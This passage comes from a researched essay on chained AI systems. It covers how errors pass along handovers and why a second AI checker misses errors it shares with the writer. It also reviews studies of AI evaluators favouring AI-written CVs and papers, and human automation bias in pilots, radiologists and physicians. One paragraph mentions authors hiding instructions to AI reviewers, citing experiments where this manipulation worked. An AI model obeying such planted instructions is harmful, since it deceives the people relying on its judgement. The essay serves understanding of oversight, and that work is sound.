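A chain that preserves facts also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced one correct name with a wrong one after the third handover in the small model's chains. Three handovers later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, and correct names survived about as often. The wrong name did no detectable damage to the other facts, but models further down the chain had no way to identify the error.

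### Why a second AI is a weaker check than it looks

Firms often add an AI checker to catch such mistakes, but it is less effective when it tends to miss the same errors the writer makes, as in the earlier example of the drafted letters. If the writer makes errors in 10% of items and the checker misses 20% of those errors, 2% of all items still contain errors after checking. If the overlap raises the checker's miss rate to 60%, that figure rises to 6%.

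Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure how far two models share mistakes. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a simplified version of the measure, suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If this actually happens on 91% of questions, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time instead of 10%. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence and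 whether both choose the same wrong answer.

Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger set. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the rate at which one model would miss another's errors. Exam questions also often include one tempting wrong answer that would fool people too, so some agreement above 33% is to be expected. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a model checking another's answer misses the error if it chooses the same wrong answer.

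Newer tests on other tasks point the same way:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, although it comes from earlier research with different questions.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates. After adjustments for extreme values, the correlation between two models' errors was between 0.60 and 0.69. None of 4,928 mixed teams did significantly better than the best team made of copies of one model.
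- On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model managed 90.5%.

These averages can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that fifteen leading models were all wrong on 22 of 680 questions, or about 3%, far more than the average correlation between pairs would predict. If the models were independent and each wrong a third of the time, they would all fail together on about one question in 14 million. Twenty-two is a small number, and some of those questions may be faulty, but adding a sixteenth similar model would probably not help much with the rest.

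Correlated errors also affect people who apply to several firms. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas only 0.3% would have got none if the firms had chosen interviewees at random. Part of that gap is reasonable, because a poorly suited applicant should rank low everywhere. But the models' ratings also differed from human ratings in similar ways, so all twenty firms could overlook an applicant for the same bad reason.

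### What better checkers catch

Even the checker that misses 60% of errors removes the other 40%, and disagreement between models can help reveal errors. In the Colombian test, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions. The majority was wrong on 15.7%, so in about nine out of ten of those cases at least one model had the right answer. A majority vote discards those correct answers. A person who checked every split vote would have a chance to catch most of the majority's mistakes, but would also have to read all the questions on which the majority was right and a few models were wrong.

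Checking in a different form can also help catch errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested models that turn a programming task into a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A tool can compare two specifications and flag any difference, so it misses errors only when both are wrong in the same way. When both were wrong and in the same formal language, they matched 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. Using two different languages reduced this to 21.9% and 5.7%, so the comparison would expose about 78% and 94% of these pairs. Most of that benefit came from comparing two attempts, and the second language added a little more.

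Ordinary prose is harder to compare so exactly, but a checker can compare a summary with its source. Goel and colleagues' AI judges had no answer key and had to mark answers from their own knowledge. A checker with the source has an easier job, since it can look up a name or number it doesn't know. With the original brief, it could find the wrong name Zeng planted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also concludes that reliability must come from better models or from grounding (giving a model reliable material to work from), because consensus doesn't provide it.

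That seems right, but these studies don't measure how many lost qualifications such a checker would catch. It may miss some, since the models that overgeneralised scientific papers had also been given the source. What it catches also depends on which source it reads. In the depot case, a checker that read the summary would find support for the director's answer. In the report it would find a mild doubt on page four, and only in the manager's notes would it find that he thought the improvement might have had nothing to do with the software.

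## How AI evaluators judge AI-written text, and how writers adapt

An AI checker can miss a mistake because it tends to make the same one. Similarly, an AI evaluator that ranks applications or papers may score a text higher because an AI system wrote it. The haulage applicant who spent an evening on her letter would then lose places to people who had a chatbot write theirs, even if hers was better.

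An AI evaluator might favour AI-written text in general, or it might favour text from its own model, which is self-preference in the strict sense. Applicants can use any good chatbot if the preference is general, but they have to guess which model the firm uses if each evaluator favours its own. The evidence for a general preference is much stronger, although most of it comes from models released in 2024 or earlier.

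### Measuring self-preference

Suppose an evaluator compares 100 pairs of CV summaries. Both summaries in a pair describe the same person, but a human wrote one and the evaluator's own model wrote the other. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, take two measures of the evaluator's preference from research on fairness in algorithms. *Statistical parity* compares how often the evaluator chooses each kind of text:

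parity bias = P(chosen | own text) − P(chosen | other text)

If the evaluator chooses its own model's summary in 80 pairs and the human one in 20, the bias is 0.8 − 0.2, or 60 percentage points. That may be reasonable, because the model may simply write better summaries. *Equal opportunity* allows for this by looking only at the summaries that deserved to win:

equal-opportunity bias = P(chosen | own text, better) − P(chosen | other text, better)

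Suppose people prefer the AI summary in 60 of the pairs and the human one in 40. The evaluator agrees with them on 57 of the 60 (95%) but only 17 of the 40 (42.5%). The difference between these rates, 52.5 points, is its equal-opportunity bias. An evaluator that always agreed with people would have a parity bias of 20 points and an equal-opportunity bias of zero.

In practice, there is no agreed list of the better summaries, so Xu and colleagues relied mostly on a regression, a statistical model that predicts the evaluator's choices from features such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the CV. They attributed any remaining advantage to authorship. The regression adjusts only for the listed features, which include long words and pronouns but can't capture whether a summary is persuasive, so they also asked 18 people to judge a sample of pairs.

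### Human CVs against AI rewrites

The experiment began with 2,245 CVs from a CV-building site, written by jobseekers before generative AI became common. Xu and colleagues removed the short summary at the top of each, typically about 50 words, and had nine models write replacements from the rest of the document. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, seeing only those two texts.

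After the adjustment for quality, the five larger models had biases of 67 to 82 points toward their own summaries. GPT-4o had the highest bias, which means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100 over another of equal measured quality. Smaller models had weaker biases (28 points for Mistral 7B), and the smallest showed no significant preference for its own text.

The set-up may have helped the models somewhat, because they wrote from the whole CV and could include useful facts that the jobseeker's summary had left out. When Xu and colleagues asked the models to polish the jobseeker's own summary, the biases generally shrank, though some models still favoured their own version by more than 90 points. Quality probably doesn't explain all of the bias, since all three models checked against human judges still chose their own summaries even where the judges thought the human one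 was better.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. They drew five candidates at a time and entered each one twice, once with the human summary and once with the evaluator's. The evaluator then chose four finalists from the ten entries. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture.

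The simulation can't separate the advantage of using the employer's model from the advantage of using any model, because no candidate in the simulated pools used a model other than the employer's. The paper nonetheless describes the result as an advantage for candidates who use the same model as the employer. Half the applications in the pools were written by people, but if nearly all of the haulage firm's six hundred applicants use chatbots, most of the advantage cancels out, and the main effect is to disadvantage the few who write their own.

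The comparisons between models are more informative about strict self-preference but much less consistent. Before any adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 28 points, and GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek-V3's, by 39 points. An applicant who correctly guessed that the firm used GPT-4o would have done better to write with DeepSeek-V3. After the adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured itself by 12 to 15.5 points, while Meta's Llama 3.3 showed little preference either way. None of these gaps was statistically significant when people judged the quality, but with so few judges the estimates were very imprecise.

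Simple fixes reduced the preference for AI summaries over human ones:

| Bias against human summaries | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore who wrote the text | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The vote looks like the better fix, but it may work partly by adding noise. If the two small models voted at random, they would agree half the time and settle the result at random, and the large model would decide the rest. That alone would halve any bias, taking GPT-4o's from 82 points to 41. The real panel's bias was 30 points, so the small models did contribute something beyond noise. But a firm that used such a panel might also lose much of the large model's good judgement, and the lower bias doesn't show that the panel chooses better candidates.

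### A taste that models share

Other evidence suggests that the preference is mostly for AI prose in general. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) used two short descriptions, one by a person and one by a model, for each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They presented the two descriptions as if they were of different items and asked five models to choose an item from the descriptions alone, showing each pair in both orders. They also had people choose, without telling them which description was by a model.

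| How often each chose the AI text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, text by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, text by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, text by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, text by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, text by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, text by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues reason that if people had chosen the AI text as often as the models did, the AI text might simply have been better. People mostly chose it less often, so the researchers think the models are biased towards AI text. The gap is clearest for products. For films, it is smaller with GPT-4's text and absent with GPT-3.5's.

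The human comparison is weak, as the researchers say. It used 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and they were not choosing anything for their own use. People are also not a neutral standard. Both descriptions were of the same product, so an unbiased shopper would have chosen the AI text about half the time. The assistants chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time, so they seem to have had a bias of their own, but the models were much further from half, at 89%.

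If evaluators do favour AI prose, people who can't or won't pay for a good model lose out, and those who pay do so partly to avoid discrimination. Laurito and colleagues call this a "gate tax".

The same data can also show whether each model preferred its own writing, because the five models that wrote the texts also did the choosing. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) compared how often models chose their own text over the human version with how often they chose other models' text over it. For products, the rates were 78.8% and 77.5%. Across all three kinds of item, the gap was 1.9 percentage points. Żatuchin tested whether chance could explain this gap by shuffling the labels of the choosing models in all 120 possible ways. The gap was at least as large in 17 of those arrangements, so it could easily be luck.

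This grid would very probably have revealed a five-point premium, but it could have missed a three-point one. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says that whether models share a taste is relevant to that business. But readers can check the analysis against public data, and it fits the mixed results for CVs. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time.

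The order of the texts also had a large effect. In the runs with enough detail to tell, a typical model chose by position rather than content for about 40% of items. In one run, GPT-3.5 chose the second film summary about nine times in ten. Presenting each pair in both orders stops this bias from favouring either writer, but the bias can still hide a preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses whichever text comes first 80% of the time, and otherwise chooses the AI text 90% of the time. Its measured preference for AI text would be only 58% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9). If a firm compares each pair of applications only once, many of its results may depend on which application came first.

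### Familiar prose and uncertain judges

Xu and colleagues attribute self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own text. They cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. But Żatuchin cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. GPT-4o also still had a bias of 61 points when it was told to ignore authorship.

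A simpler explanation is that models favour text they find predictable. Researchers measure this with *perplexity*. If a model gives the successive words of a text probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text has a perplexity of 10 if the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance, and 50 if it gave every word a one-in-fifty chance. A model builds its own text largely from words it considers likely, so that text usually has low perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues, whose work Żatuchin describes, found that AI judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores regardless of who wrote it. On this account, a model can favour its own text without recognising it. If one model's text also has low perplexity for other models, this would explain why they all chose GPT-4's product descriptions so often. The applicant's odd sentence about covering the night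 rota would count against her because it was unexpected, which is a poor reason to reject someone with an unusual career.

Style seems to affect how strongly AI evaluators prefer their own writing. Żatuchin reports that Chen and colleagues cut this self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in the same style.

Some apparent self-preference may just be poor judging. A model that gets a question wrong will often fail to see why its answer is wrong, and may vote for it over a correct one. That looks like favouritism, but the model might vote for anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model:

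self-preference = P(votes for own inferior answer) − P(votes for another model's inferior answer)

A small Qwen model gave a 37.6% probability to its own inferior answers on a test of general helpfulness. To separate self-preference from poor judging, Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the probability it gave to other models' inferior answers, which left 4.9 percentage points. The same subtraction lowered the figure for Google's Gemma 2 from 43.5% to 22.9 points. When the researchers reran the experiments of four well-known papers, poor judging accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

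This suggests that many reports exaggerated how much models favour themselves over other models. It doesn't undermine the comparisons with human writing, because those had no wrong answer for the judge to overlook.

Results for newer models are similarly mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Żatuchin's summary, self-preference disappeared on three of the four qualities scored once the researchers controlled for text quality and each judge's strictness. But merely labelling a text as the judge's own changed its score. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which Żatuchin also cites, tested 20 judges on pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down.

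Preferences for related models may be more consistent. Two other 2026 studies in Żatuchin's review found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 11.5 points. However, these newer tests mostly compare models with one another, so they can't show whether current models still pass over human-written CVs as often as 2024 models did.

### Kinder reviews for AI-assisted papers

Laboratory tests do not settle whether any of this changes real decisions. Machine learning conferences are a good place to look because they publish many of their papers and reviews. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences. One of the three, ICML, began matching authors and reviewers by their declared approach to AI in 2026.

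Sharma and colleagues used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model wrote, and counted any text above 15% as AI-assisted. A person still submitted each review and could change whatever the AI had suggested. The average scores below are on a scale of 1 to 10 and come from ICLR 2024 and 2025. ICLR also publishes the papers it rejects.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
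|---|---|---|---|
| **Human paper** | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| **AI-assisted paper** | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both kinds of paper, by 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.25 points for the others. The 0.38-point difference barely changed when Sharma and colleagues allowed for differences between research areas. At first sight, AI-assisted reviews seem to favour AI-assisted papers.

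Another possible explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards all weak papers. In the left-hand column, human reviewers scored AI-assisted papers about a point lower than human papers, so the AI-assisted ones may have been weaker on average, perhaps because less experienced authors rely more on AI. Leniency towards weak papers would then produce much the same table without any favouritism towards AI-assisted ones.

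Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers who use AI score every weak paper 0.6 points higher than they otherwise would, and score strong papers the same. If a third of human-written papers are weak, their average rises by 0.2. If three-quarters of AI-assisted papers are weak, their average rises by 0.45. Someone comparing the averages would conclude that AI-assisted reviews favor AI-assisted papers, raising their scores more than twice as much, although every weak paper got the same increase. Statisticians call this *confounding*, in which a third factor, here the quality of the paper, is related to both the use of AI in writing and the size of the increase, and creates a misleading link between them.

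Sharma and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. They used one human review as a rough guide to each paper's quality, then looked at how the other reviewers scored it. AI-assisted reviews gave the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews did, but the gap disappeared for good papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of papers with scores of 3 or less, compared with 2.2% of those with scores of 8 or more.

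They also compared reviews of the same paper for 10,945 papers that had received both kinds. The extra kindness to AI-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to about 0.10, on the edge of statistical significance. The remaining gap could reflect leniency towards weak papers, because the AI-assisted papers in this group were still weaker on average. Among accepted papers, the four averages in the table were all between 6.41 and 6.55, with no significant sign of favouritism.

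Among papers of middling quality, however, the regression still found a statistically significant effect of about half a point of extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers. The effect disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, but they had only 131 AI-assisted papers of middling quality for that comparison and could have missed a small amount of favouritism. They also could not tell which model had helped with which text, so they tested whether AI favours AI, not whether a model favours its own text.

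### Reviews that hardly separate good papers from bad

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews of several hundred papers without a human reviewer. It gave almost all the ICLR papers scores between 6 and 7, a mild recommendation to accept on ICLR's scale, regardless of what human reviewers had thought of them.

Leniency alone does little harm to a ranking, because adding two points to every paper's score leaves the order unchanged. But when a bad paper gets 6.3 and an excellent one gets 6.6, chance differences in wording or file order can decide which ranks higher. The haulage firm's recruiter would have the same problem if he opened the top fifteen of six hundred applications and the scores around fifteenth place were nearly identical.

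Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025), in *Gen-Review*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. They used a service that runs on GPT-4o to generate nearly 82,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2025, simulating a conscientious but overworked reviewer who uploads the paper and asks for a review. The AI's ratings agreed with the conference's decisions only for accepted papers. A reviewer who recommended almost every paper would produce the same pattern, and would be of little use to a conference that must reject most papers.

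GPT-4o was stricter than the conference, however, when Sharma and colleagues gave it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to make the final decisions. It accepted 44 papers, all of which were among the 107 that the conference had accepted. Because the model was too generous when it read papers but too strict when it read other people's reviews, a firm can't correct for its leniency by subtracting a fixed amount. It would have to measure the model's scores on the task in question.

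Reviewers who used AI did much better than GPT-4o alone. Their scores still distinguished strong papers from weak ones and agreed with the final decision 73.8% of the time, against 77.7% for human reviews. They may have lowered the AI's scores, or used it only to write up opinions they already held. Readers can't tell which from the final text, though it matters a great deal to whether the review was meaningful.

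### Writing for an AI reader

People who know or suspect that software will read their work have reason to change how they write, but the changes don't always help them. In the caption experiment by Almog and colleagues, people who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote longer ones in less time, and the captions were worse for their length.

People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions got lower marks from ChatGPT than people who expected a human (an average of 6.05 against 6.32 out of 9), but slightly higher marks from the graduate students (5.07 against 4.97). The students gave roughly an extra point for every 100 characters, so the 22 extra characters in the average caption written for ChatGPT should have earned about 0.22 points. These captions gained only 0.10, which means they were weaker apart from their length.

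ChatGPT rewarded length only about half as much as the students did. Almog and colleagues suspect that people kept their captions short for a human judge because they assumed humans prefer concise writing. If so, the writers misjudged the preferences of both the students and ChatGPT.

People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions used more outside help. Pasted text appeared in 20.1% of their captions, against 10.4% of those written for a human judge. This helped them with the students, who gave higher marks to captions with pasted text. When Almog and colleagues looked at pasted and unpasted captions separately, the students' marks no longer differed significantly between people who had expected ChatGPT and people who had expected a human. ChatGPT still gave higher marks to those who had expected a human.

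Pride may explain part of the difference. People with a human judge rated how happy a high score would make them, apart from the money, at an average of 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for those with ChatGPT. The gap is modest, but an applicant may well take less trouble over a letter that she thinks no person will read. Expecting an easier marker doesn't explain the difference, because people competed for bonuses only against others with the same judge.

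Publishers of web pages can adapt more systematically, because they can test many versions of a page and see which ones AI search tools use. Żatuchin describes work by Wu and colleagues, who tried to learn what Gemini, GPT and Claude favour in web content. Between 79% and 84% of the rules they found applied to all three models, so a publisher could write one version for all of them. Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to AI readers in their text. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which such manipulation of AI reviewers worked.

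Job applicants often have to satisfy both an AI evaluator and a human one, and the two favour different writing. Almog and colleagues cite a study in which people assessing applications to a non-governmental organisation marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, without being told to. AI evaluators may instead favour such letters. At the haulage firm, software screens the letters before the recruiter sees them. Suppose an applicant's own letter has a 20% chance of passing the software, and the recruiter rings half of the people whose letters reach him. She then has a 10% chance of a call. If using a chatbot raises her chance of passing the software to 30% but lowers the recruiter's rate to 40%, her overall chance rises to 12%, so the chatbot helps her. These numbers are invented, and the result would reverse if the recruiter disliked AI prose more strongly. But he can only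 mark down letters that reach him, and the software may already have removed most of the ones he would have preferred.

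## How well people check what AI has produced

A person often stands at the end of an AI-to-AI pipeline, like the haulage recruiter with his ranked list or the director with her answer about late deliveries. Firms rely on this person to catch the AI systems' mistakes. Psychologists have tested how well people do this in flight simulators, baggage searches and hospital reading rooms. People with an automated aid often miss errors they would have caught without it, but the same aids can still improve results overall. It therefore matters both how many errors the reviewer misses and how many correct results the reviewer spoils.

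### Opening, examining and noticing

To catch an error, a reviewer has to open the item, examine it and notice that something is wrong:

share of errors caught = share opened × share of those examined × chance of noticing

Strictly, each factor refers only to the items that contain errors. A recruiter who opens half of the applications may open well over half of the misjudged ones if he has a good idea which ones are likely to be wrong.

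Suppose an AI system processes 1,000 items and makes an error in 10% of them. Its owners replace it with a system that makes errors in 1%, and because the new system is cheap and usually right, they use it for 5,000 items. Reviewers examined every item from the old system. With the new one, they open 80% of the items and examine half of those, though they are still as good at noticing an error in an item they examine. These numbers are illustrative.

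| | First system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Items with errors | 100 | 50 |
| Share opened | 100% | 80% |
| Share of those examined | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of noticing | 70% | 70% |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 28% |
| Errors that get through | 30 | 36 |
| Errors that get through per 1,000 items | 30 | 7.2 |

An applicant would much prefer the better system, because her risk of an uncorrected error is about three-quarters lower. But the total number of uncorrected errors has risen from 30 to 36, which matters more to a regulator or a complaints department.

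The increase depends on the extra volume. If the better system handled only 1,000 items, it would make ten errors, so fewer would get through than before even if nobody checked them. With 5,000 items it makes 50 errors, and reviewers have to catch 40% of them to keep the number that get through at 30.

Volume mostly affects the first factor, because review capacity is limited. Software teams face this problem with code written by AI. Experiments are more informative about the other two factors, because they usually show participants every case.

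### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. Eighty students flew short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

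Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them, and students who had the aid missed 41% of these, while students with only the gauges missed 3%, Aviation Today (2000) reported. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed this wrong advice 65% of the time. Skitka's fuller account in *Automation*, a report for NASA, adds that 23% of them followed it all six times and only one student never did.

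These students underrated the aid. It gave a prompt for 94% of events, but they guessed 81% on average, and they underestimated how often its advice was correct by a similar amount. People can evidently doubt a system in general and still follow its advice in a particular case. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts. People also tend to make less effort when they share a task with others, and they may treat a computer as another member of the group.

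Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Five other indicators could have shown the pilots that there was no fire, and the experimenters had reminded them of this beforehand. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they wrote in a later questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

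It is hard to tell which factor failed in such cases. A pilot who shuts down the engine may not have looked at the other indicators, may have seen them but trusted the message more, or may have looked at them without taking in what they showed. The first is a failure to examine, the other two are closer to failures to notice, and the two kinds of failure probably need different remedies.

The students with the aid did better overall, however. According to Skitka, they responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for the students without it. They gained about 11.2 on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6.2 on the twelve where it failed. If those rates held, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. (The abstract of the 1999 paper says that students without automation did better, which is true only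 of the events on which the aid failed.)

### Less attention when errors are rare

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Skitka's students were in this position because the joystick needed constant attention. A recruiter who also has interviews to arrange is in the same position.

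Some complacency is reasonable. A recruiter with ten free hours should spend few of them checking a system that is nearly always right. But he judges how often it is right from the errors he finds, and he finds fewer as he checks less. After a while, he can't tell whether he is finding fewer errors because the system has improved or because he has stopped checking it.

People also search less thoroughly for things they seldom find, even without automation. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this with a simple search task. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

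The usual explanation is that people give up sooner. If the last fifty displays had no target, a quick look at the next one seems enough. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* notes that in many of these misses, the observer never looked at the target before deciding it was absent. In the three-factor model, this is mostly a fall in the share of items examined. Job experience does not seem to eliminate the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and calls the effect stubborn.

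Still, rarity alone doesn't produce the result in the table. In 1,000 of Wolfe and colleagues' displays, people would miss about 35 targets when half of the displays contained one (7% of 500) but only three when 1% did (30% of 10). At the lower rate, people would have to check nearly twelve times as many displays before they missed more targets in total. The drop in the illustrative example, from 70% to 28%, is also steeper than the drop in the experiment, from 93% to 70%, and would probably require complacency or lack of time as well.

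People are much worse at spotting very rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, published in 2014, analysed a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This could matter for AI because systems make many kinds of error. If a drafting system makes a mistake in one letter in a hundred, it might invent a driving licence in only one in a thousand, and a reviewer who has never seen that happen is unlikely to look for it.

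An invented licence is also harder to recognise than a gun in a suitcase, because it looks exactly like a real one in print. But a reader can reread a letter, while players of a game have to hurry. The percentages from visual searches may therefore not apply to text, although people probably do read less carefully when they expect to find nothing wrong.

### Answers that arrive first

In most pipelines, the reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion. A recruiter, for example, sees a score beside each name before opening the letter. This encourages *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI suggestion before making their own judgement became more likely to defer to it. The researchers saw this effect in both laypeople and experienced clinicians,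 though they had expected it less from the clinicians.

An early experiment on AI advice, published in 2023, shows how large the effect of a wrong suggestion can be. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, though in fact the experimenters had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results:

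| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, though still on fewer than half of the images. A firm that tested its reviewers only on cases where the AI was right would not learn which of them it could rely on.

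These gaps combine the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones, so they overstate how much the wrong suggestions misled radiologists. A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, allows a cleaner comparison because its nine readers assessed the same 20 scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

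Both studies suggest that expertise gives some protection, but they disagree about whether that protection is complete, and nine readers are too few to settle the question. Experts can probably form an opinion more quickly and are more confident in it when a machine disagrees.

### Doctors given wrong chatbot advice

The reasons a chatbot gives with its answer might help a doctor see that the answer is wrong, or might make it more convincing. A randomised trial in Pakistan tested what happens when the advice contains errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *Trust or Verify?* and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

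All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Other doctors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

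Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The average probably understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation. Half of the flawed group's recommendations had no errors, so if the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors.

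The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Its error rate was also artificially high. Physicians have more chance to become suspicious when recommendations are wrong half the time than when one in a hundred is wrong, although those in the trial may not have realised how often the advice was wrong. The result still suggests that a course on AI's weaknesses is not enough protection, even when people are free to ignore the AI.

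A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), gave 72 physicians six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of the six. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

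The lights showed how three AI models from different families rated each recommendation. This was a good way to find errors that researchers had inserted into one model's output, because the other models had no particular reason to make the same errors. Ordinary mistakes may be harder to find. If all three models rate the same wrong diagnosis as correct, the light will be green, and the physician may check even less than she would have without it.

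### Good advice that people don't use

People also reject correct AI advice. Radiology societies from several countries warn about this in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, which calls it algorithmic aversion and treats it as the opposite of automation bias.

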